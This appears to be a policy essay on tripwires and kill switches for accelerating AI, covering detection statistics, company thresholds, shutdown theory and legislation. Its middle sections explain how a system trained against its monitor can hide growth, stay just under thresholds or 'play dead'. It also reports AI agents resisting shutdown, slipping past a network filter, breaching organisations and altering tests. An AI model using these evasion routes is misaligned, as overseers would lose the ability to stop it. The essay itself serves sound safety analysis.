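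The designer must also choose how weak an acceleration the monitor should detect. If ℓ can be arbitrarily small, no test that uses a fixed number of improvements works in every case. The waiting times under a tiny acceleration look almost exactly like those under steady growth, so the test raises an alarm almost equally often in both. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss nearly 95% of the weakest accelerations.

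Weak acceleration also leaves more time before the explosion, which makes this result less alarming. Suppose ε is 0.039 instead of 0.39 and each improvement adds 1%. By the formula, the observer needs about 600 improvements, which take almost three years. At that point the explosion is still about 11 years away. A designer can reasonably ignore accelerations too weak to matter within the next few years, as long as the monitor keeps running.

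An observer who knows that progress is accelerating still can't tell exactly how much time is left. Li and colleagues show that even with every parameter known, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same as the explosion approaches. For doubling-sized improvements, they calculate that a response that takes twelve months must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response started on the first day would be too late to have that chance.

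### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Even a correct report that AI progress is accelerating leaves the cause open. Companies may have bought more computing power or hired more researchers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates this kind of progress from a feedback loop with a reproduction number similar to the multiplication factor k in a reactor:

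R = χa / σ.

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. As with k, the threshold is 1.

For the growth equation with full automation, R equals λ/β, so R = 1 is the same threshold as ε = 0. Burtsev's version also applies while people still do much of the research. An AI system that proposes excellent experiments adds little to R if nobody has time to run them.

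Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a self-amplifying loop. More money, computing power or staff can speed up research without changing R, and a loop that has just passed R = 1 amplifies improvements very slowly. In his model, the growth rate of a small improvement can't exceed ln R divided by the delay before the improvement returns as better research. With a delay of six months and R at 1.1, the improvement would take at least 3.6 years to double, and the loop would look like ordinary progress during that time.

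Burtsev's simulations include an example of each case. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level he labels AGI (broadly human-level ability) and 96 years to reach a much higher level he labels ASI. Weak feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years even though R never reaches 1. With stronger feedback, AGI arrives after 13 years, and R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before then. A monitor that started checking for self-amplification only at AGI would miss the period when R was above 1. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts.

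He also shows that a loop can run through several companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 further units at that company and, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs, 0.5 at the other. Each company on its own has an R of 0.6 and appears stable, but each unit leads to 1.1 further units across the two companies, so the improvement grows. A tripwire inside one company could not detect this, however accurate it was.

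Burtsev's distinction affects what a tripwire should measure. An alarm on the speed of progress is still useful because fast progress can be dangerous whatever its cause. The reproduction number would show whether progress would probably keep accelerating if spending stopped rising. Estimating it requires experiments, such as giving some research teams the current AI model and comparable teams the previous one, then measuring how much each team contributes to the next model. Burtsev found that existing data aren't enough to separate the quantities in his formula.

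### A test that claims to certify safety

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. Operators would use records of power, data traffic and benchmark scores to certify that runaway growth is impossible, and would shut systems down automatically if the measurements crossed a threshold.

The main quantity is the elasticity p, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. In the growth equation, p equals 1 + ε. If p stays above 1 by a fixed margin at all higher levels of capability, capability reaches infinity in finite time. If p is at most 1 and outside resources don't add unlimited growth, this doesn't happen.

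The difficulty lies in estimating p. The test assumes that p is at most 1 and rejects this only if the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above 1. Jafari and colleagues say that failure to reject, together with a limit on resources, certifies that no explosion will occur. Suppose the estimate is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3. Subtracting 0.49 gives 0.81, so the test doesn't reject, although the best estimate indicates runaway growth. If better data reduced the standard error to 0.1, the test would reject at the same estimate. Under this rule, worse measurements make a safety certificate easier to obtain.

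A safer rule would require the estimate plus its margin of error to be below 1. Even then, the result would describe only the period in the data. Ord points out that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will become singular, because that depends on how the system behaves at levels it hasn't reached. An AI system might pass the test for years and then remove a bottleneck in research.

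The resource condition doesn't solve this. It uses physical limits on power, memory and data transfer to cap the speed of improvement. It also assumes that, at a given level of resources, this cap rises at most roughly in proportion to capability. That comes close to assuming the answer, since the dispute is about whether better AI makes research more than proportionally faster. The paper describes a case in which better algorithms alone are enough to cause a runaway while computing resources stay fixed.

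The guarantees for safety controls are conditional in the same way. Jafari and colleagues prove that an explosion can't occur if a power cap, a limit on computing jobs or a mandatory evaluation keeps improvement below a suitable curve. They don't prove that any particular power cap would do this, and they leave out the detailed design of the controllers. A cap may still be worthwhile because it slows progress and gives people more time.

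"No explosion" is also a weak form of safety, because even capability that doubled every day would count as non-singular. Even if the certificate were sound, a stability tripwire would need a limit on how fast capability can grow.

### Growth thresholds at AI companies

The companies' rules compare the current speed of AI progress with a past speed. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers to AI development becoming substantially faster than its historical rate, but gives no number.

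The growth equation gives an idea of how late these thresholds are. The time left before the explosion is 1/(εg), so it halves when the growth rate g doubles. With the central estimates and very small improvements, the explosion is 16.7 months away at the start, 8.3 months away when progress is twice as fast, and 3.3 months away when it is five times as fast. Waiting several months to confirm a fivefold acceleration could use up the remaining time.

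The comparison is rough. It assumes that the company measures acceleration from the start of the feedback loop, whereas OpenAI compares progress with 2024, when it was probably slower, so progress could cross OpenAI's threshold earlier in the process. A deployment delay would also leave more time. OpenAI's framework includes an earlier trigger, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, which doesn't require progress to have sped up already.

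Anthropic's condition that AI must be the cause prevents a false alarm when the company simply buys more computers. But it requires someone to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Burtsev's work shows why this estimate is difficult, and relying on it leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

### What the measured series show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different doubling times depending on where the series begins.

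| Start of the series | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth rate compared with the full series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.5 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.2 times |

A tripwire set at a twofold acceleration would trip if it compared growth since 2024 with growth over the full series, but not if it compared that same growth with growth since 2023. The designer has to fix the baseline beforehand, because otherwise people can choose it afterwards to get the answer they prefer.

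The estimate for the most recent period is also uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Anthropic later gave a doubling time of roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. With a four-month doubling time, growth would be about 1.6 times as fast as in the full series, which is below a twofold threshold.

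By then METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The monitor therefore lost reliable measurements just when a change in the growth rate would have been most informative.

A time horizon can also accelerate without a runaway in general ability. Ord compares it with the mean time between failures. A machine that fails in 10% of its hours runs for about 10 hours between failures. Cutting the failure rate to 1% and then to 0.1% raises that time to 100 and then 1,000 hours, although the share of successful hours rises only from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%. A perfectly reliable machine would have an infinite time between failures but would still do only the same kind of work.

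Other measures have the same problem. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, but exponentially in their odds of winning. The same progress can thus be faster than exponential on one scale and not on another. Growth that is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, remains so on any other scale that goes to infinity with the first, but nobody can establish from a finite series that growth is singular. A tripwire therefore has to use a property that depends on the scale, so the scale should measure something that matters, such as the time needed to develop the next model.

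Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the index apparently sped up once and then held steady. If points on the index corresponded to doublings of A, the growth equation with ε at 0.39 and a 4.5-month doubling time would have doubled the yearly gain in about eight months. The rate instead stayed nearly constant for two years, although the equation assumes full automation, which AI companies haven't reached.

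Progress can accelerate in one field while the overall index stays on trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the newest models performed above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. An average over many abilities could hide an acceleration like this, much as averaged neutron readings hid local oscillations at Caorso. Monitoring each field separately would reveal such a change sooner but produce more false alarms.

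Companies now also measure the research process itself. OpenAI recorded 3.1 days of agent running time for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio doesn't measure effective research labour, and that OpenAI's use of computing power was also growing. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although it used its own models for the ratings.

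Although AI leads 26% of the work, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The two findings are compatible because people still lead the other 74%. Even if the AI-led share took no time, research would take 74% as long, making it at most 1.35 times as fast. This assumes that the rest takes as long as before and that the mix of tasks stays the same. Under these assumptions, the AI-led share would have to reach 50% before the pace could double, and 80% before it could rise fivefold. A threshold on the share could therefore give a warning before a threshold on the pace, provided that someone other than the models being measured checked the ratings.

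## Can the monitored system or its owner defeat the tripwire?

A tripwire with sound statistics can still fail if the metric stops tracking the danger, the system avoids or resists the cut-off, or the owner moves the threshold. Unlike a reactor core, an AI system can adapt to its monitor, because its developers train it and choose which versions to keep.

### Training a system against its own monitor

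A metric is useful only while it rises with the danger. It can stop doing so if developers use the monitor's output to select or train the system.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of an agent system, of which 100 are unstable. Its monitor trips on 95% of the unstable versions and 2% of the stable ones, and the company discards every version that trips. That leaves 882 stable versions and 5 unstable ones, so the monitor has worked well. The company then keeps the ten fastest. If the unstable versions are faster because they start extra agents, five of the ten are unstable, and the monitor has already missed all five once. If it missed them by chance, a second test would probably catch them. If they share a feature that hides their growth, it will miss them again, and the 95% detection rate no longer applies to the versions in use.

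Training can produce the same result more quickly. A system that loses reward whenever the monitor trips will learn to avoid tripping it. It may stop growing, or it may grow in a way the metric doesn't measure. For example, if the metric is the number of active agents, each agent can do more work. If 100 agents each do 10% more work every hour, the count stays at 100 while their total work per hour grows about a hundredfold in 48 hours.

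A system can defeat a tripwire without intending to deceive anyone, but a more capable system might also hide its growth deliberately. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), points out that a tripwire's designers may not know what to look for, especially if the AI wishes to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not guarantee that the company can always show its models won't commit serious sabotage, citing the possibility that AI will become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

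One defence is to monitor something the system needs for its work, such as computing time or electricity. Another is to keep at least one monitor out of training and selection. If that monitor trips and the others don't, the system has probably learned to get around them. The company then has to find the cause, because retraining until the reserved monitor stops tripping would train the system against that one too.

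### Growth just below the threshold

A growth threshold permits any growth below it, for as long as the growth lasts. Suppose a tripwire acts at 10% an hour and the metric grows at 9%. If the metric starts at 100 and the damage limit is 10,000, the time-budget formula gives

t = ln(10,000/100) / ln(1.09) = 4.605 / 0.0862 = 53 hours.

At 10% an hour the metric would have taken 48 hours to reach the same level, so staying under the threshold delays the damage by only five hours. The growth rate could settle below the threshold because training penalised anything faster, or because staff who know the rule schedule their launches to avoid setting off the tripwire.

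Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because accumulating noise can hide slow growth. A threshold on the metric's level catches slow growth too. If it is set at 5,000, it leaves eight hours at 9% growth, which is just enough for a duty officer who needs six hours and a cut-off that takes one. A company could also require a person's approval each time the metric doubles. Someone would then have to approve the growth six times before the metric reached 10,000, however slowly it grew.

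### The off-switch game

A tripwire that fires correctly is still useless if the system can disable the cut-off. An AI can have a reason to disable it even without a survival instinct, because it can't complete most tasks once it is shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

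1. Act at once, bypassing the human. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative.
2. Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in this case waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

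The table illustrates this with an action worth either +10 or −10. The last column gives the human error rate above which the robot does better by acting at once.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Gain from waiting | Highest human error rate the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
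| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

With equal stakes like these, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The main objection to the scheme is that a robot certain of its goal would therefore accept the switch only if the human never erred, and real people do err. Ignoring the switch can be right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child turn it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would also ignore a competent adult.

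*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that has to estimate the human's preferences from data. If the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The paper concludes that developers should avoid machine-learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

The same calculation applies to an automatic monitor. A robot that weighs harms as the company does, and has no special knowledge of its own stability, would accept the training-run tripwire described earlier whenever the company would, which is when an instability does more than about 21 times as much harm as a spurious trip. A robot that underestimated the harm of an instability enough would reject the tripwire, because nearly all of its trips are spurious.

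### Safe interruptibility

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, staff stop the robot and carry it back in. Suppose fetching earns 10 points a day and sorting earns 6, and it rains on half the days. If an interrupted day earns nothing, fetching averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although the staff only meant to protect it from the rain.

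The solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's action and keep it out of what the robot learns about the world. Some learning algorithms already do this. Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action that could follow. If staff force the robot back inside, the best next action is still to carry on fetching, so fetching keeps its full value. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually follows, so every interruption lowers the value of going out. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify Sarsa to remove this effect. The robot still needs enough uninterrupted days to learn what fetching is worth.

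A tripwire that stops an agent during training is an interruption of this kind, and frequent false trips would give a susceptible algorithm many chances to learn to avoid them.

The main objection is that an agent that disregards interruptions when it learns has no reason to protect its off switch. If the fastest way to finish a task disables the switch, nothing in the agent's learning discourages this. The off-switch game was partly a response to this weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to make robots accept shutdown could at best make a robot indifferent to its switch.

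### Making shutdown the AI's own goal

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) proposes giving the AI the goal of being shut down. Developers would make the goal hard to reach directly and could offer shutdown as a reward for useful work. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would shut itself down.

Conitzer develops this into a tripwire that the AI aims to trigger. He places the AI inside two sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it and reach a shutdown button. For example, if developers are worried about unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If they are worried that the AI could manipulate people, they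 could set puzzles about what people think and feel that are easier than real manipulation.

The main objection is that an AI might do harm to get itself shut down. It could cause a disaster so that people switch it off, or first build other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Instructions to shut down quickly and without side effects are hard to specify exactly. A language model might also follow its earlier training instead of these instructions. For example, if it had learned to complete every objective, it could put off shutdown until it had finished its other work.

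Conitzer shows that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI under four assumptions:

- Some lower level of ability, enough to escape the inner sandbox, comes before every dangerous one.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

He calls these assumptions strong. A sudden jump in ability would break the second, much as growth can be too fast for a detector to catch. The last assumption depends entirely on the owner. A company whose AI kept shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI resumed its tasks, which amounts to raising the threshold each time the tripwire is triggered.

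### When a small change stops the shutdown

An AI that shuts down reliably in tests may not do so in use, where conditions are slightly different. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) analyses this mathematically, modelling the AI's situation as a set of states, with rewards and with probabilities of moving between states. Some states are "safe", meaning that the AI has shut down and can't leave them.

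The result is partly reassuring. If all nearly optimal behaviour in the test environment leads to shutdown within N steps on average, then behaviour that meets a stricter standard of near-optimality in a sufficiently similar environment leads to shutdown within N + 1 steps on average. For systems such as language models, which respond to similar inputs in similar ways, Gunter and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change.

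The first guarantee has an exception called playing dead, in which the AI enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Suppose real shutdown earns 0 points a step and a new sleep state earns 0.001. However small the difference, an AI that maximises its points will choose the sleep state and stay there, so its time to shutdown goes from one step to infinity. A count of active agents would be zero in both cases, so the tripwire's metric couldn't confirm that the cut-off had worked.

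Designers can define the safe states strictly. Gunter and colleagues suggest treating a shutdown as safe only if it happens within five minutes, or only if the AI has not created agents elsewhere, although they expect such agents to be hard to count.

Some of the most capable language models have resisted shutdown in tests, according to Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026). How much this matters is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the informal and mathematical arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears for humanity's survival. But much milder resistance can defeat a tripwire, since an agent that delays its shutdown by a few hours could use up the whole time budget.

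### How Anthropic revised its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment.

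Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since a RAND report described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

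Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace of development. Grace raised the same worry about tripwires more than a decade earlier.

Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwire capabilities in 2024, led the revision. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that rigid commitments can push a company to meet the letter of a rule rather than its purpose, and reports that the old policy put distorting pressure on risk assessment. Tripwires generally have this weakness when triggering them is very disruptive. If crossing a threshold could halt a company for years, the people who read the metric have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't been crossed.

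Critics replied that a pledge the company can rewrite at any time was never a commitment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Others argued that Anthropic should use its influence to build political support for a pause instead of treating the lack of support as fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said the episode confirmed his view that the policy was empty. According to the post, some observers now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

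Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it means that the threshold, as a tripwire, protected the public only for as long as the company agreed with it. The old policy did have some effect before it was revised, and Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

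The current policy still requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to stop in a close race against less careful rivals, which is the situation that most worries the critics.

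### Redefining the acceleration threshold

Anthropic also changed its growth threshold twice in less than five months. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI progress must be speeding up or be expected to speed up. A steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

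Suppose a company's models had been improving ninefold a year on some combined measure of computing power and efficiency. In Anthropic's terms, doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. Now suppose ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would drop to threefold a year, and AI research tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the measured pace hasn't changed, so the threshold is not crossed.

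Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway growth, and the policy has a separate trigger for models that could replace all of its research staff. But by then the company would depend on AI for half its rate of progress, and the pace could jump if the other obstacles eased. Each revision resolved a real ambiguity, but an outsider can't easily tell a clarification from a raised threshold when the same company writes the rule, takes the measurements and faces the consequences if the tripwire fires.

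### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India.

| Company and date of the news | What came before | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | It could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of capability | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
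| OpenAI, 18 August | The Hugging Face incident | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | External cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models |

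The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses support Karnofsky's claim that a company may stop without a binding pledge, since Anthropic paused particular activities six months after dropping its own pledge. But three of the four pauses followed an incident, when the danger was no longer ambiguous, and the fourth followed an assessment of one model's abilities. A growth threshold is supposed to trigger before either kind of evidence exists.

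The companies also gave up fairly little progress in the August pauses. If AI capabilities double every four months, a company that stopped all progress for two weeks would forgo about 8% growth, and these pauses stopped only part of the work. They are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for many months while a rival caught up. OpenAI's September pause is a harder test, because the company made resuming training depend on better safeguards, not on a date. But OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are good enough.

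## Who should be able to shut an AI system down, and on what trigger?

The organisation that runs an AI system can usually stop it fastest, but it also bears much of the loss from stopping it. Several American legislators therefore want to require developers to keep a working kill switch, and some want the government to be able to order its use. Judging by the texts and their sponsors' descriptions, the American and European rules rely on human judgement or on evidence that an incident has already happened, and none uses a measured growth rate as the trigger.

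### What a shutdown acts on

An AI agent has several parts, often on different companies' computers. The model runs in a data centre, a program calls the model and carries out its instructions, and passwords or digital keys give that program access to other systems. *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, a blog post from the IT services company Acora, therefore describes a shutdown as a coordinated process rather than a single button. Staff can intervene at several points.

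| Point of intervention | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | That copy of the agent | Other copies, and programs the agent has started |
| Its credentials | New logins by the agent | Open sessions, and accounts the agent has created |
| Its network access | Contact with other systems | Work on its own machine, and programs it has left elsewhere |
| The model service | Every agent that calls the model there | Ordinary programs that agents have installed, and copies of the model on other computers |
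| The data centre | Everything running there, including unrelated work | Anything in other data centres |

If each agent has its own identity and permissions, an organisation can revoke one agent's access without locking out anyone else. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes several security specialists who recommend this. One of them also favours sending agents' requests through a gateway that checks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden spike in the number of calls. The gateway would be a good place for a growth threshold, since it could both count the requests and block them.

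Stopping an agent does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. Suppose an agent tells a cloud provider at noon to start 50 machines at midnight, and staff stop the agent at one o'clock. The machines will still start, because the instruction is stored on the provider's computers. Stopping the agent also does not cancel emails or payments it has already sent. EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel outstanding orders as well as stop their algorithms.

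The number of instructions waiting equals the rate at which agents send them multiplied by the average wait. If a group of agents sends 200 instructions a minute and each waits three minutes, about 600 are pending when the agents stop. Staff can cancel them only if there is a record of what the agents sent and the receiving systems accept cancellations. A gateway could also hold irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, for a few minutes. This would slow ordinary work, so it makes sense only where a mistake would do serious damage.

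A complete shutdown also requires a list of every copy, which OpenAI lacked after the Hugging Face incident.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access to limit what an agent can do. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the advice also recommends keeping an emergency shutdown capability, so that an organisation can quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. The organisation using the agent controls the shutdown and has to judge what counts as unexpected. The advice isn't binding, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

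Many organisations would struggle to act on a shutdown trigger. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers AI systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, are offered to others, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The department could change these limits by rule.

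Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department could order any of these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, if it determines that one of four "covered incidents" has occurred:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
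- Unintended conduct by the AI kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The limit on deaths and damage is a threshold on the level of harm that has already happened. The other incidents can occur before any harm, but officials have to judge whether they have occurred. Read literally, the definition of loss of control covers very minor cases, such as a coding agent that alters a test so that its faulty program passes. The bill limits the consequences by requiring the department to respond proportionately.

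The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. A company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out an order, and it has up to 15 days to report an incident. Under the 48-hour time budget used in the earlier examples, the report could arrive almost two weeks after the damage. An appeal doesn't suspend the department's order. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request fails automatically if the department hasn't decided within five days of receiving it.

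The bill would not require companies to test their shutdown switches. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company might find out during an emergency that its switch doesn't work and still escape a penalty. Otherwise, the maximum penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department could perhaps require drills in its rules, since a company can hardly claim to maintain a capability it has never tested.

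It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. One could reply that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, and that about 5% of the agents ran on a released model. The bill could avoid this dispute by exempting only tests that stay within their approved environment.

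On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch, but would let them decide when to use it. Kennedy described the danger as a model that operates beyond effective human control, for example after repeatedly improving itself. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that such a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy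 refused because he expected another study to cause further delay. A single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the outcome is little evidence of how many senators support the bill. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations control agents on their own networks, whoever built them. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Josh Gottheimer's office, describes national standards for finding every agent, verifying who built it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The safeguards could protect an organisation under attack by letting it block an unknown agent without waiting for the developer, but they would not stop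 the agent from attacking someone else.

Two other bills would give the government power over AI development as well as finished products. Under the Frontier Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development before an incident occurs if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the Internet or disabled, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports. It would also permanently ban the development of superintelligence, which goes much further than requiring a kill switch.

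California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training and of every copy they controlled. They would also have had to write down beforehand the conditions for a shutdown, which could have included a growth threshold. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

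### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate provisions for particular uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The people who oversee such a system decide when to stop it, and they must be able to do so with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

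Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. This power is slower than an emergency stop, and narrower because taking a model off the European market does not stop copies elsewhere. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This level threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not when a model must stop.

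| Rule or proposal | Who decides on a shutdown | Trigger | Required speed | Testing of the switch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | No fixed deadline | Not required | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
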